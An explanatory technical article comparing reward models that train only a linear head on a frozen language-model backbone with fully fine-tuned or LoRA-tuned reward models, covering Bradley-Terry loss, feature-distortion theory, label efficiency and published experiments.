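# Reward Models with Frozen Backbones and Linear Heads Compared with Fully Fine-Tuned Reward Models

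## How a reward model is built and which parts of it are trained

A reward model is a neural network that gives a prompt and a response a single score meant to track human preference. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers closer to what people want. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns from their choices, and the language model (the "policy") is then trained to produce responses that score high. Paying people to judge every response in this last stage would be too expensive, so the reward model scores them instead. Reward models also have simpler uses, such as filtering training data or picking the best of several answers.

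Nearly every reward model starts from an existing language model. The developer can keep that network fixed and train only a small readout on top of it, or fine-tune all of its weights on preference data. Training only the readout takes far less compute, but it is unclear how much accuracy this loses and whether it improves robustness.

### From language model to reward model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. In an ordinary language model, a final output layer multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a large matrix to produce one number per token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that matrix with a single vector, so the model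 outputs one number. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a reward model built this way from a fine-tuned GPT-3.

Everything below the output layer is the backbone. Let $h$ be the hidden state at the last token, after the backbone has processed the prompt and the response as one text. The reward head is a vector $w$ of the same length, and the score is

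$$r = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

The last token is the usual choice because each hidden state in these models depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last one covers the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard method discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

Many implementations add a constant $b$ to this formula. The constant never affects which of two responses wins, since both scores contain it. Most implementations also rescale the hidden state with a layer norm just before the head, so the head is linear in the rescaled hidden state. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, writes the score as $r = w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b$.

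### The Bradley-Terry loss

People find it hard to give consistent absolute marks, so most training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons turns two scores into a probability. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, then

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

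and the loss for that pair is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the other.

Suppose a toy backbone produces hidden states with two entries. The preferred response has $h = (1.0, 0.5)$, the other has $h = (0.4, 0.9)$, and the head's weights are $w = (2, 1)$. The scores are $2 \times 1.0 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ and $2 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.9 = 1.7$. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first response is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37.

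The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. A score of 2.5 means nothing by itself, so developers usually shift the scores after training to give them a fixed zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero.

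In the same example, the predicted probability of the correct outcome is 0.69, so the error is 0.31. Gradient descent moves $w$ in proportion to 0.31 times the difference between the two hidden states, $(0.6, -0.4)$. With a step size of 1, the head becomes roughly $(2.19, 0.88)$, the probability rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.32. In a frozen-backbone reward model, only $w$ changes. The hidden states are constants, so training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between them, a convex problem with no bad local minima.

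In a fully fine-tuned reward model, the same error also produces gradients for the hidden states. These push the preferred response's $h$ along $w$ and the other response's $h$ in the opposite direction, and backpropagation passes them on to every layer of the backbone, so the representation itself changes to suit the task. Since $w$ usually starts out random, the earliest pushes have arbitrary directions, which is one reason fine-tuning can damage features that were already useful.

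### How much of the network to train

Today's reward models follow a design from OpenAI's early work on RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) initialized their reward model as a random linear function of a language model's final embedding, because a reward model "needs to understand language". The language model was a GPT-2 with 774 million weights and a hidden width of 1,280, so the new part was a vector of 1,280 numbers. Labelers chose the best of four responses, and the loss extended the Bradley-Terry loss from two options to four.

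Ziegler and colleagues then trained the whole network, not just the new vector. They had at most 60,000 labels for its 774 million weights, and they made a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Stiennon and colleagues kept the design, adding a random linear head to a model they had already fine-tuned on summaries. Full fine-tuning became the norm. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretrained backbone plus a random head as common practice, and its baseline trains both parts. The method has hardly changed since. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on judging cultural propriety, adds a random linear head to two Qwen3 models, one with 0.6 billion weights and one with 4 billion, and fine-tunes everything for two epochs.

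A developer can also choose an option between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning, such as training the head and the top few layers while keeping the lower layers fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps every original weight fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each selected weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

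*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the dimensions of a typical case, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its output layer has about 524 million weights, and the linear head that replaces it has 4,096. The other rows are calculated from the same dimensions, and the shares are fractions of the 7.5 billion weights left after the output layer is removed.

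| Trainable part (Llama 3 8B) | Trainable weights | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Head, plus rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices of every layer | 6.8 million | 0.09% |
| Head and the top 4 of 32 layers | 872 million | 12% |
| All weights | 7.5 billion | 100% |

The number of trainable weights only roughly indicates how much the representation can change. LoRA trains far fewer weights than the four-layer option, but it can alter the computation from the first layer onwards. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) combined the two approaches on small backbones of 150 and 400 million weights, varying the number of frozen lower layers and the rank of DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the weights' size and direction separately. On reasoning data, DoRA clearly beat full-rank fine-tuning, so training more weights is not always better, at least at that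 scale.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Updating the whole model took too much compute, so the method freezes the language-model part and updates only the head.

### How researchers measure a reward model

The basic measure of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and the upper limit is well below 100% because people disagree. In the InstructGPT data, the labelers who produced the training set agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two labelers judge each pair independently, a predictor that always picks the more popular response would match a given labeler between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread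 evenly. OpenAI's reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on labelers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on other labelers. On data like these, a five-point gap between two reward models is large.

In-distribution accuracy is measured on test pairs from the same source as the training pairs, and out-of-distribution accuracy on pairs from other sources. Yang and colleagues trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and held out 8,000 pairs for the in-distribution test. They tested out-of-distribution accuracy on HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), human judgments on MT-Bench questions, and RewardBench. Out-of-distribution accuracy matters more in practice, since a policy in training soon produces responses unlike those the labelers saw.

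RewardBench and its successors are public test sets for comparing reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The prompts cover six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and the final score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, so accuracy figures from the two benchmarks cannot be compared.

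Accuracy on fixed responses is only a proxy for usefulness. A more direct test is best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses from a policy, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and measures its actual quality. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 samples per prompt, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Average benchmark score and average best-of-n result correlated at 0.87. The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning against the reward model much less well. Even for best-of-n, a correlation across 113 models of widely varying quality does not establish which of two similar models is better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains linear heads on frozen vision-language models, also warns that higher preference accuracy need not give better best-of-n selection.

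Measuring true quality takes a great deal of human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a stronger reward model, which they called the gold model. This 6-billion-parameter model labeled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. As optimization proceeds, the gold score rises and then falls, a decline called overoptimization, while the proxy score keeps climbing.

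For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$. The fitted constant $\alpha$ measures the initial gain, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that gain wears off. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so a robust reward model has a small $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

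*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this set-up, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. However, the gold model is itself a reward model, which is a weakness when comparing frozen-backbone and fully fine-tuned proxies. Yang and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter gold model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. A fully fine-tuned proxy may make some of the same errors as this gold model, and the gold score cannot reveal those errors.

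### Two questions to ask of any comparison

A frozen backbone can be a plain language model or one already trained on preferences. If a researcher freezes the backbone of a fully fine-tuned reward model and fits a new head to it, the hidden states still carry what the backbone learned from preference training. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the final hidden state of a trained reward model a "preference representation". A good result with a preference-trained backbone is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

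Instruction-tuned chat models fall somewhere in between, since their developers have often used preference data too. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two chat models descended from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, and the reward models' scores differed in ways that suggest abilities from the chat training carry over.

A linear head can only compute a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state, while a head with an extra layer and a nonlinearity can compute new features from them. With a hidden width of 4,096 and 1,024 intermediate units, the nonlinear head has about 4.2 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the linear one. The "frozen" baseline of Yang and colleagues uses a nonlinear head on an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a linear head would do.

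## What theory predicts for frozen and fine-tuned features

Training a linear head on a frozen backbone is an ordinary statistics problem with a single best answer, but training the whole network has no such answer, and its result depends on where training starts. This difference leads to predictions about when each kind of reward model should do better.

### Why training only the head is a convex problem

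For preference pair $i$, let $x_i = h_c - h_r$ be the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With a frozen backbone, the Bradley-Terry loss over $n$ pairs depends only on the head's weights:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot x_i}\right)$$

A smooth function is convex if its slope never decreases along any straight line. Let $p_i = \sigma(w\cdot x_i)$ be the predicted probability of the correct outcome. Along a direction $u$, the slope of the loss changes at the rate

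$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(u\cdot x_i)^2$$

Every term is a square times a positive number, so the sum is never negative. The loss is therefore convex.

The loss is convex, but it can still have many minimizers or none. If no pair differs along some direction, the loss is flat in that direction, which always happens when there are fewer pairs than entries in the hidden state. If some head ranks every training pair correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss, so no finite head is best. The toy pair from the previous section, with $x = (0.6, -0.4)$, has both problems.

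Adding a quadratic penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, gives the loss a single minimum. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so two different heads can't both have the lowest loss, because the head halfway between them would have a lower one. For the toy pair with $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum is at $w = (1.39, -0.92)$, where the predicted probability is 0.77. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

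The random seed and the order of the data therefore have no effect on the final head if the optimizer converges. Each label also has little effect, because replacing one of the $n$ pairs changes the gradient by at most $2G/n$, where $G$ is the length of the longest $x_i$. The penalty makes the gradient grow by at least $\lambda$ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the best head moves by at most $2G/(\lambda n)$. With $G = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10,000 pairs, one mislabeled pair can shift $w$ by at most 0.002.

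Larger models are more fragile. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes reward models that memorize their data and collapse on a second pass over it. The first stage of training used about 4 million pairs. A head with a few thousand weights could not memorize that many pairs, so the backbone was presumably trained too. By contrast, a second pass only brings the weights of a penalized linear head on a frozen backbone closer to the same minimum.

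Freezing the backbone also leaves fewer settings to tune. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on image classifiers. They tuned only the strength of the regularization penalty for most of their frozen networks. For full fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates on most datasets and used a decay schedule and early stopping. A developer who freezes the backbone still has to choose which layer and token to read features from.

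### What a linear head cannot learn

A linear head can only learn a preference that already appears as a direction in the hidden states. If two responses have the same hidden state, they get the same score.

The hidden state can also contain information in a form that a linear head can't use. Suppose one entry records a response's length as 1, 2 or 3, and labelers prefer medium-length answers. To score those highest from this entry alone, the head would need a weight $w$ with $2w > w$ and $2w > 3w$, which is impossible, so it can favour long answers or short ones but not medium ones.

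Preferences that depend on the prompt cause a similar problem. Suppose one entry of the hidden state records whether the user asked for a brief answer and another records the response's length. Both responses share the prompt, so the first entry cancels out of the difference, and the length entry has the same weight for every prompt. The head can learn to prefer brevity when the user asks for it only if the backbone already computes something like "too long for this prompt". The backbone may well do so, since the last token's hidden state depends on both the prompt and the response. If it doesn't, full fine-tuning can add this feature, but head-only training can't.

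### How fine-tuning can distort good features

The ability to change features also carries a risk. Kumar and colleagues analysed it in a network simple enough for proofs, with output $f(x) = v\cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns an input with $d$ entries into $k$ features, and $v$ is a linear head. They assumed the following:

- The true output is itself a linear function of $k$ features, and the pretrained $B$ is close to the matrix that computes them. The distance between the two is $\epsilon$.
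- The training inputs cover only some directions of the input space. A typical case might have 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions.
- The out-of-distribution inputs also vary along directions that the training inputs lack.
- Training minimizes squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps.

The network $f(x) = v\,(b\cdot x)$ has two inputs and a single feature. Let the pretrained feature be $b = (1, 1)$ and the true output be $b \cdot x$, so pretraining has found the right feature. Every training input lies along $(1, 0)$, and the correct output at $(1, 0)$ is 1. With $b$ frozen, training sets $v = 1$. The network then correctly predicts 1 at $(0, 1)$, although no training input lay in that direction.

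Now train both parts, starting from a head of $v = 0.1$. The gradient flow is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its initial value, $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$. Solving these two equations gives $v = 0.79$ and $b = (1.27, 1)$. The trained network fits the training inputs exactly but predicts 0.79 at $(0, 1)$, where the correct answer is 1.

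The head started too small and had to grow. The feature grew too and supplied part of the needed increase, so the head stopped short of 1. No training input affected $b_2$, so nothing made up for the shortfall at $(0, 1)$. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping early would not have helped, because $v$ rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.79, so the prediction at $(0, 1)$ was worse at every earlier moment.

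Their main theorem puts a floor under the out-of-distribution error $L_{\text{ood}}$ at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $w_\star$ is the true linear function of the input, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. $\theta$ is the largest angle between the pretrained feature directions and the directions missing from the training data. The initial head $v_0$ has error $\varphi$ relative to the correct head $v_\star$, where $\varphi^2 = |(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star\cdot v_\star)^2|$. This error is usually large when $v_0$ is random.

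A second theorem shows that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of the frozen network's out-of-distribution error to the fine-tuned network's approaches zero. The theorems guarantee error in only some of the missing directions, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that it occurs in all of them. The theorems also assume a linear network, whereas transformers are nonlinear.

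Reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss instead of squared error, but the toy example still applies. Fine-tuning now leaves features unchanged along any direction in which no two paired responses differ. Suppose every training pair differs by $(1, 0)$, and labelers choose the first response 73% of the time, as a true score difference of 1 implies. The loss is lowest at $vb_1 = 1$, and $b_1^2 - v^2$ still stays constant during training, so fine-tuning again ends at $v = 0.79$.

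The distortion gets worse if the labelers always choose the first response. The loss then keeps falling as $v$ and $b_1$ grow without limit, while $b_2$ stays at 1. Consider a new pair that differs by $(1, -2)$. The true score difference is $-1$, but the fine-tuned model computes $v(b_1 - 2)$, which turns positive once $b_1$ passes 2. The model then ranks the new pair incorrectly, and by that point it gives the training labels a probability of 97%. With the feature frozen, both inputs keep equal weight, so the model ranks this pair correctly however large $v$ becomes.

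### When the pretrained feature is missing something

The result reverses if pretraining left out a direction that the true output depends on. Suppose the pretrained feature is $b = (1, 0)$ and the true output is still $x_1 + x_2$. For example, $x_1$ could be a response's fluency and $x_2$ its accuracy. The training inputs are now $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with a correct output of 1.

The frozen network computes $v x_1$, so it outputs 0 at $(0, 1)$ for every value of $v$. It gives the same score to two responses that differ only in accuracy, so it does no better than chance on those pairs, however many labels it is trained on. Fine-tuning from $v = 0.1$ changes $b_2$ and ends very close to $v = 1$ and $b = (1, 1)$, which is correct everywhere. It succeeds only because the training data included $(0, 1)$. With inputs along $(1, 0)$ alone, $b_2$ would have stayed at 0 and both methods would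 have failed at $(0, 1)$.

Kumar and colleagues prove the general version. If the pretrained features can't express the true function and fine-tuning reaches a local minimum, fine-tuning almost surely has lower in-distribution error than a linear head trained on frozen features.

They also tested how feature quality affected results on Living-17, an image dataset in which a network learns animal categories from some subtypes and is tested on others. With features from an older pretraining method that were about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy out of distribution and the frozen network reached 66%. With the better features, the frozen network reached 82% and fine-tuning reached 78%.

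### Training the head first

Because the error floor in the theorem depends on the initial head, the developer may be able to lower it by training the head alone until it fits, then unfreezing the backbone and training everything. In the first toy example, the head reaches $v = 1$ while the backbone is frozen. The training error is then zero, so the gradients vanish and $b$ stays at $(1, 1)$ after unfreezing. Kumar and colleagues prove that with perfect pretrained features this two-stage method has no out-of-distribution error, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some. They have no comparable guarantee for imperfect features.

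The supporting experiments date from early 2022 and cover only image classification. Kumar and colleagues trained networks on six datasets and tested them under ten distribution shifts, such as from sketches to photographs. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, backbone frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
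| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The frozen networks beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the training data closely. The training sets ranged from 20,000 to over a million images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen networks.

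Their check of the mechanism is less decisive. In the theory, features don't move at all for inputs in untrained directions. In the real networks on Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of out-of-distribution images almost as much as those of in-distribution images, by an average of 0.0167 compared with 0.0188. Training the head before fine-tuning cut both to about 0.001. These results support training the head first more strongly than they support the theory's exact explanation of why it helps.

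Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested the method on 13 text-classification datasets with RoBERTa-base, a small language model. Training the head first beat ordinary fine-tuning both in and out of distribution. They give another reason for the gain. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger. On one dataset, their overall size rose from 0.95 to 24.8. With larger head weights, a small change in the features produces a large change in the output, so the backbone needs to change less. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning the full model, larger head weights almost always led to smaller feature changes.

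Large heads also make a model overconfident. Tomihari and Sato corrected this by dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data. Dividing a reward model's scores by a constant wouldn't change which response scores higher, but it would change the strength of the reward in reinforcement learning, where developers usually weigh the score against a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

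The analysis also extends to LoRA. In the linear setting, LoRA approximates full fine-tuning, except that the contribution of feature changes is scaled by a constant that depends on the rank and the size of the initial random weights. On the same dataset, feature changes accounted for about 20% of the predicted initial change in output under full fine-tuning and 0.04% under LoRA. LoRA with a small rank and small initial weights should therefore behave much like a frozen backbone, at least early in training. The analysis covers a single pass of training and assumes the network stays close to its starting point.

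Nobody appears to have published a test of head-first training on a reward model. Yang and colleagues cite feature distortion as their reason for keeping the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head and continuing to train it on text generation during preference training, which discourages the hidden states from drifting. They also compared frozen and fine-tuned reward models. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model did clearly better on one of two out-of-distribution tests.

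A related approach is to give the head a higher learning rate than the backbone. *PIRA* (2025), a reward-model method, does this to protect what the backbone learned in pretraining. In the first toy example, a head that learns ten times as fast as the feature ends at $v = 0.96$ instead of 0.79, which removes most of the error. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that training the head first worked better than raising its learning rate.

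### How many labels each method needs

A frozen-backbone reward model has few weights to estimate, so it should need few labels. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the exact rates, assuming a fixed feature map, such as a frozen backbone, and a true reward that is linear in those features. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true score gaps on the training pairs.

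For a hidden state with $d$ entries and $n$ labeled pairs, earlier work had established that the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{n}$$

Halving the error takes twice as many labels, and doubling the width of the hidden state doubles the number of labels needed. Yao and colleagues show that the rate improves if the true reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ entries. It becomes

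$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

For a hidden width of 4,096 and a reward that depends on 100 entries, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 371, so the number of labels needed falls roughly elevenfold, ignoring constants. The rate has the same form as in ordinary sparse regression on numerical measurements, even though each label carries at most one bit.

Achieving this rate exactly would require searching every possible set of $k$ entries, which is infeasible. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero. The problem stays convex, but the solution may not be unique. If the training differences are sufficiently varied, the error is at most of order $k\log d/n$, close to the best possible. Without that condition, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The penalty should shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. It improved accuracy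 in Yao and colleagues' experiments with language models.

The sparsity assumption may not hold. It requires human preferences to depend on only a few entries of the hidden state, but rotating the hidden states could spread that dependence across all the entries without changing what a linear head can compute. It isn't obvious why pretraining would align preferences with a few entries. The result also covers only error on the training pairs, not error under distribution shift. If the true reward isn't linear in the features, some error remains however large $n$ becomes.

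*Q-Probe* (2024) shows both the benefit and the limit of frozen features. The method trains a linear model, called a probe, on a language model's hidden states to choose among sampled answers. On human preference data, the probe reached its best performance with only 20% of the labels and gained almost nothing from the rest.

The corresponding argument for full fine-tuning is much weaker, because counting weights greatly overestimates how many labels it needs. Ziegler and colleagues trained about 12,900 weights per label and still got a useful reward model. Fine-tuning and training from scratch minimize the same loss over the same weights and differ only in where they start, so the pretrained starting point must explain much of why so few labels are enough. No simple formula gives the number of labels that fine-tuning needs. Kumar and colleagues cite 2019 image classification experiments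 in which frozen networks could do better with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

More data also weakens the case for freezing under distribution shift, though adding near-identical pairs would not help much. Feature distortion causes errors along directions that the training pairs don't cover, and a larger, more varied dataset covers more of them.

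If the pretrained hidden states linearly encode most of what people care about, a frozen-backbone reward model should outperform a fully fine-tuned one when labels are scarce or when the test data differ greatly from the training data. Its advantage under shift should grow as pretrained models improve. The fully fine-tuned model should do better when labels are plentiful and varied and the test data resemble the training data, and its advantage should be largest where the pretrained features lack something that people's preferences depend on.

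## The same language model trained frozen and unfrozen

To measure how much freezing the backbone hurts performance, a researcher has to train two reward models from the same backbone on the same preference pairs, updating the backbone in only one. Yang and colleagues come close to this design. They started from Google's Gemma-2B-it and drew training sets of 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

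The unfrozen model in these experiments used LoRA with rank 32, so the main results compare a frozen backbone with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained every weight of a backbone only in a separate run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and they report no results for a frozen version of that model.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
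|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | LoRA | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |

On in-distribution pairs, the LoRA model leads by 3.9 points with 8,000 training pairs, 4.9 with 40,000 and 8.3 with 400,000. The test set has 8,000 pairs, so the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point. The tables give one figure per model and no spread across random seeds, but a lead this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

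### More labels helped only the unfrozen model

Training on fifty times as much data raised the LoRA model's in-distribution accuracy by 6 points and the frozen model's by 1.6. The frozen model had gained the full 1.6 points by 40,000 pairs. Its MT-Bench accuracy rose by 1.9 points over the whole range, and its HHH-Alignment accuracy fell by 2.4.

Theory predicts a plateau like this for a small head. Gemma-2B's hidden state has 2,048 entries, so 40,000 pairs already give a linear head about 20 labels per weight. More labels mostly refine weights that are already well estimated, and they can't add a feature that the hidden state lacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features alone are not enough for preference learning.

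Yang and colleagues' training settings weaken that conclusion somewhat. They trained every reward model for two passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, and chose two passes because the validation loss of their LoRA models had nearly stopped falling by then. A head trained alone usually needs a much larger learning rate. The smallest frozen run, with 8,000 pairs in batches of 16, took 1,000 steps. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight in the head could move much more than 0.01 in total, and the run may well have stopped short of the best head. Too few steps probably don't explain the whole plateau, though, because the 400,000-pair run took ten times as many steps as the 40,000-pair run and ended no higher.

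The LoRA results are also hard to interpret because every model made two passes over its data, so more data always meant longer training. Either could explain the LoRA model's gains. Tomihari and Sato's analysis suggests that LoRA behaves much like a frozen backbone early in training, which would fit the LoRA model's lead growing between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

It is also unclear whether the frozen model had a linear or nonlinear head. The paper's main text describes the head as nonlinear, but an appendix states that all baselines use a standard software class with a linear head. If the head was nonlinear, a linear one would probably also have levelled off near 64% or lower, because a nonlinear head of reasonable width can compute anything a linear one can. If the head was linear, a nonlinear one might have closed part of the gap.

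### The frozen model's lead out of distribution

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model beat the LoRA model by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to feature distortion. On MT-Bench the two models tied.

The public release of HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about 3.2 points, and a lead of 3.7 points amounts to about eight pairs. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagreed can show a difference between them. If they disagreed on 50 pairs, for example, a lead of eight means that the frozen model was right on 29 and the LoRA model on 21, and fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The result is compatible with feature distortion, but also with no difference between the models.

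With 400,000 training pairs, the LoRA model leads by 7 points on the same test. That is about 15 test pairs, which is harder to put down to chance, so the strongest out-of-distribution result in these tables favours the unfrozen model.

A weaker form of the theory's prediction, that unfreezing helps less out of distribution than in distribution, held at every data size. Unfreezing gained 0.1, 0.9 and 1.7 points on MT-Bench (out of distribution), compared with 3.9, 4.9 and 8.3 on Unified-Feedback (in distribution). Most of what the LoRA model learned about its training distribution didn't carry over to MT-Bench, but it did no harm there. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, full fine-tuning did worse than training only a linear head under most distribution shifts.

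Yang and colleagues report no frozen results on RewardBench or with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger backbone. Their frozen results therefore come from one small model and three test sets.

### Fine-tuning while preserving text generation

Yang and colleagues' own method, which they call the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), is a third option. It updates the backbone through LoRA while continuing to train the original output layer on text generation. The training loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a text-generation loss:

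$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the chosen response $y_c$ given the prompt $x$. By default, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. $L_{\text{text}}$ rises when the output layer gets worse at predicting text from the changed hidden states.

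If a chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of $-1$, then $\log\pi = -100$, $\beta\log\pi = -10$, and the text loss is $-\log\sigma(-10)$, which is almost exactly 10. Unless the response is very short, the sigmoid makes almost no difference, and the text loss is nearly equal to the ordinary language-modelling loss divided by ten. In this example, the text loss multiplied by $\alpha$ adds 0.1 to the total, while the reward loss of a model that is guessing adds about 0.69.

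This also explains one of the paper's side experiments. Yang and colleagues tried the ordinary language-modelling loss without the sigmoid and found that it needed a different value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the product of the default $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it performed about as well as the original (73.3%, 80.2% and 73.6% on the three tests with 400,000 pairs).

Yang and colleagues derive GRM by looking for a reward model that fits the preference data while an adversarial policy tries to maximize its score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The optimal policy gives a response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Substituting this policy into the objective yields two text-generation terms. One raises the probability of chosen responses, and the other is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which raises the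 probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In the derivation, the reward determines the policy exactly. GRM instead lets the language model's output layer learn separately, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee anything about it.

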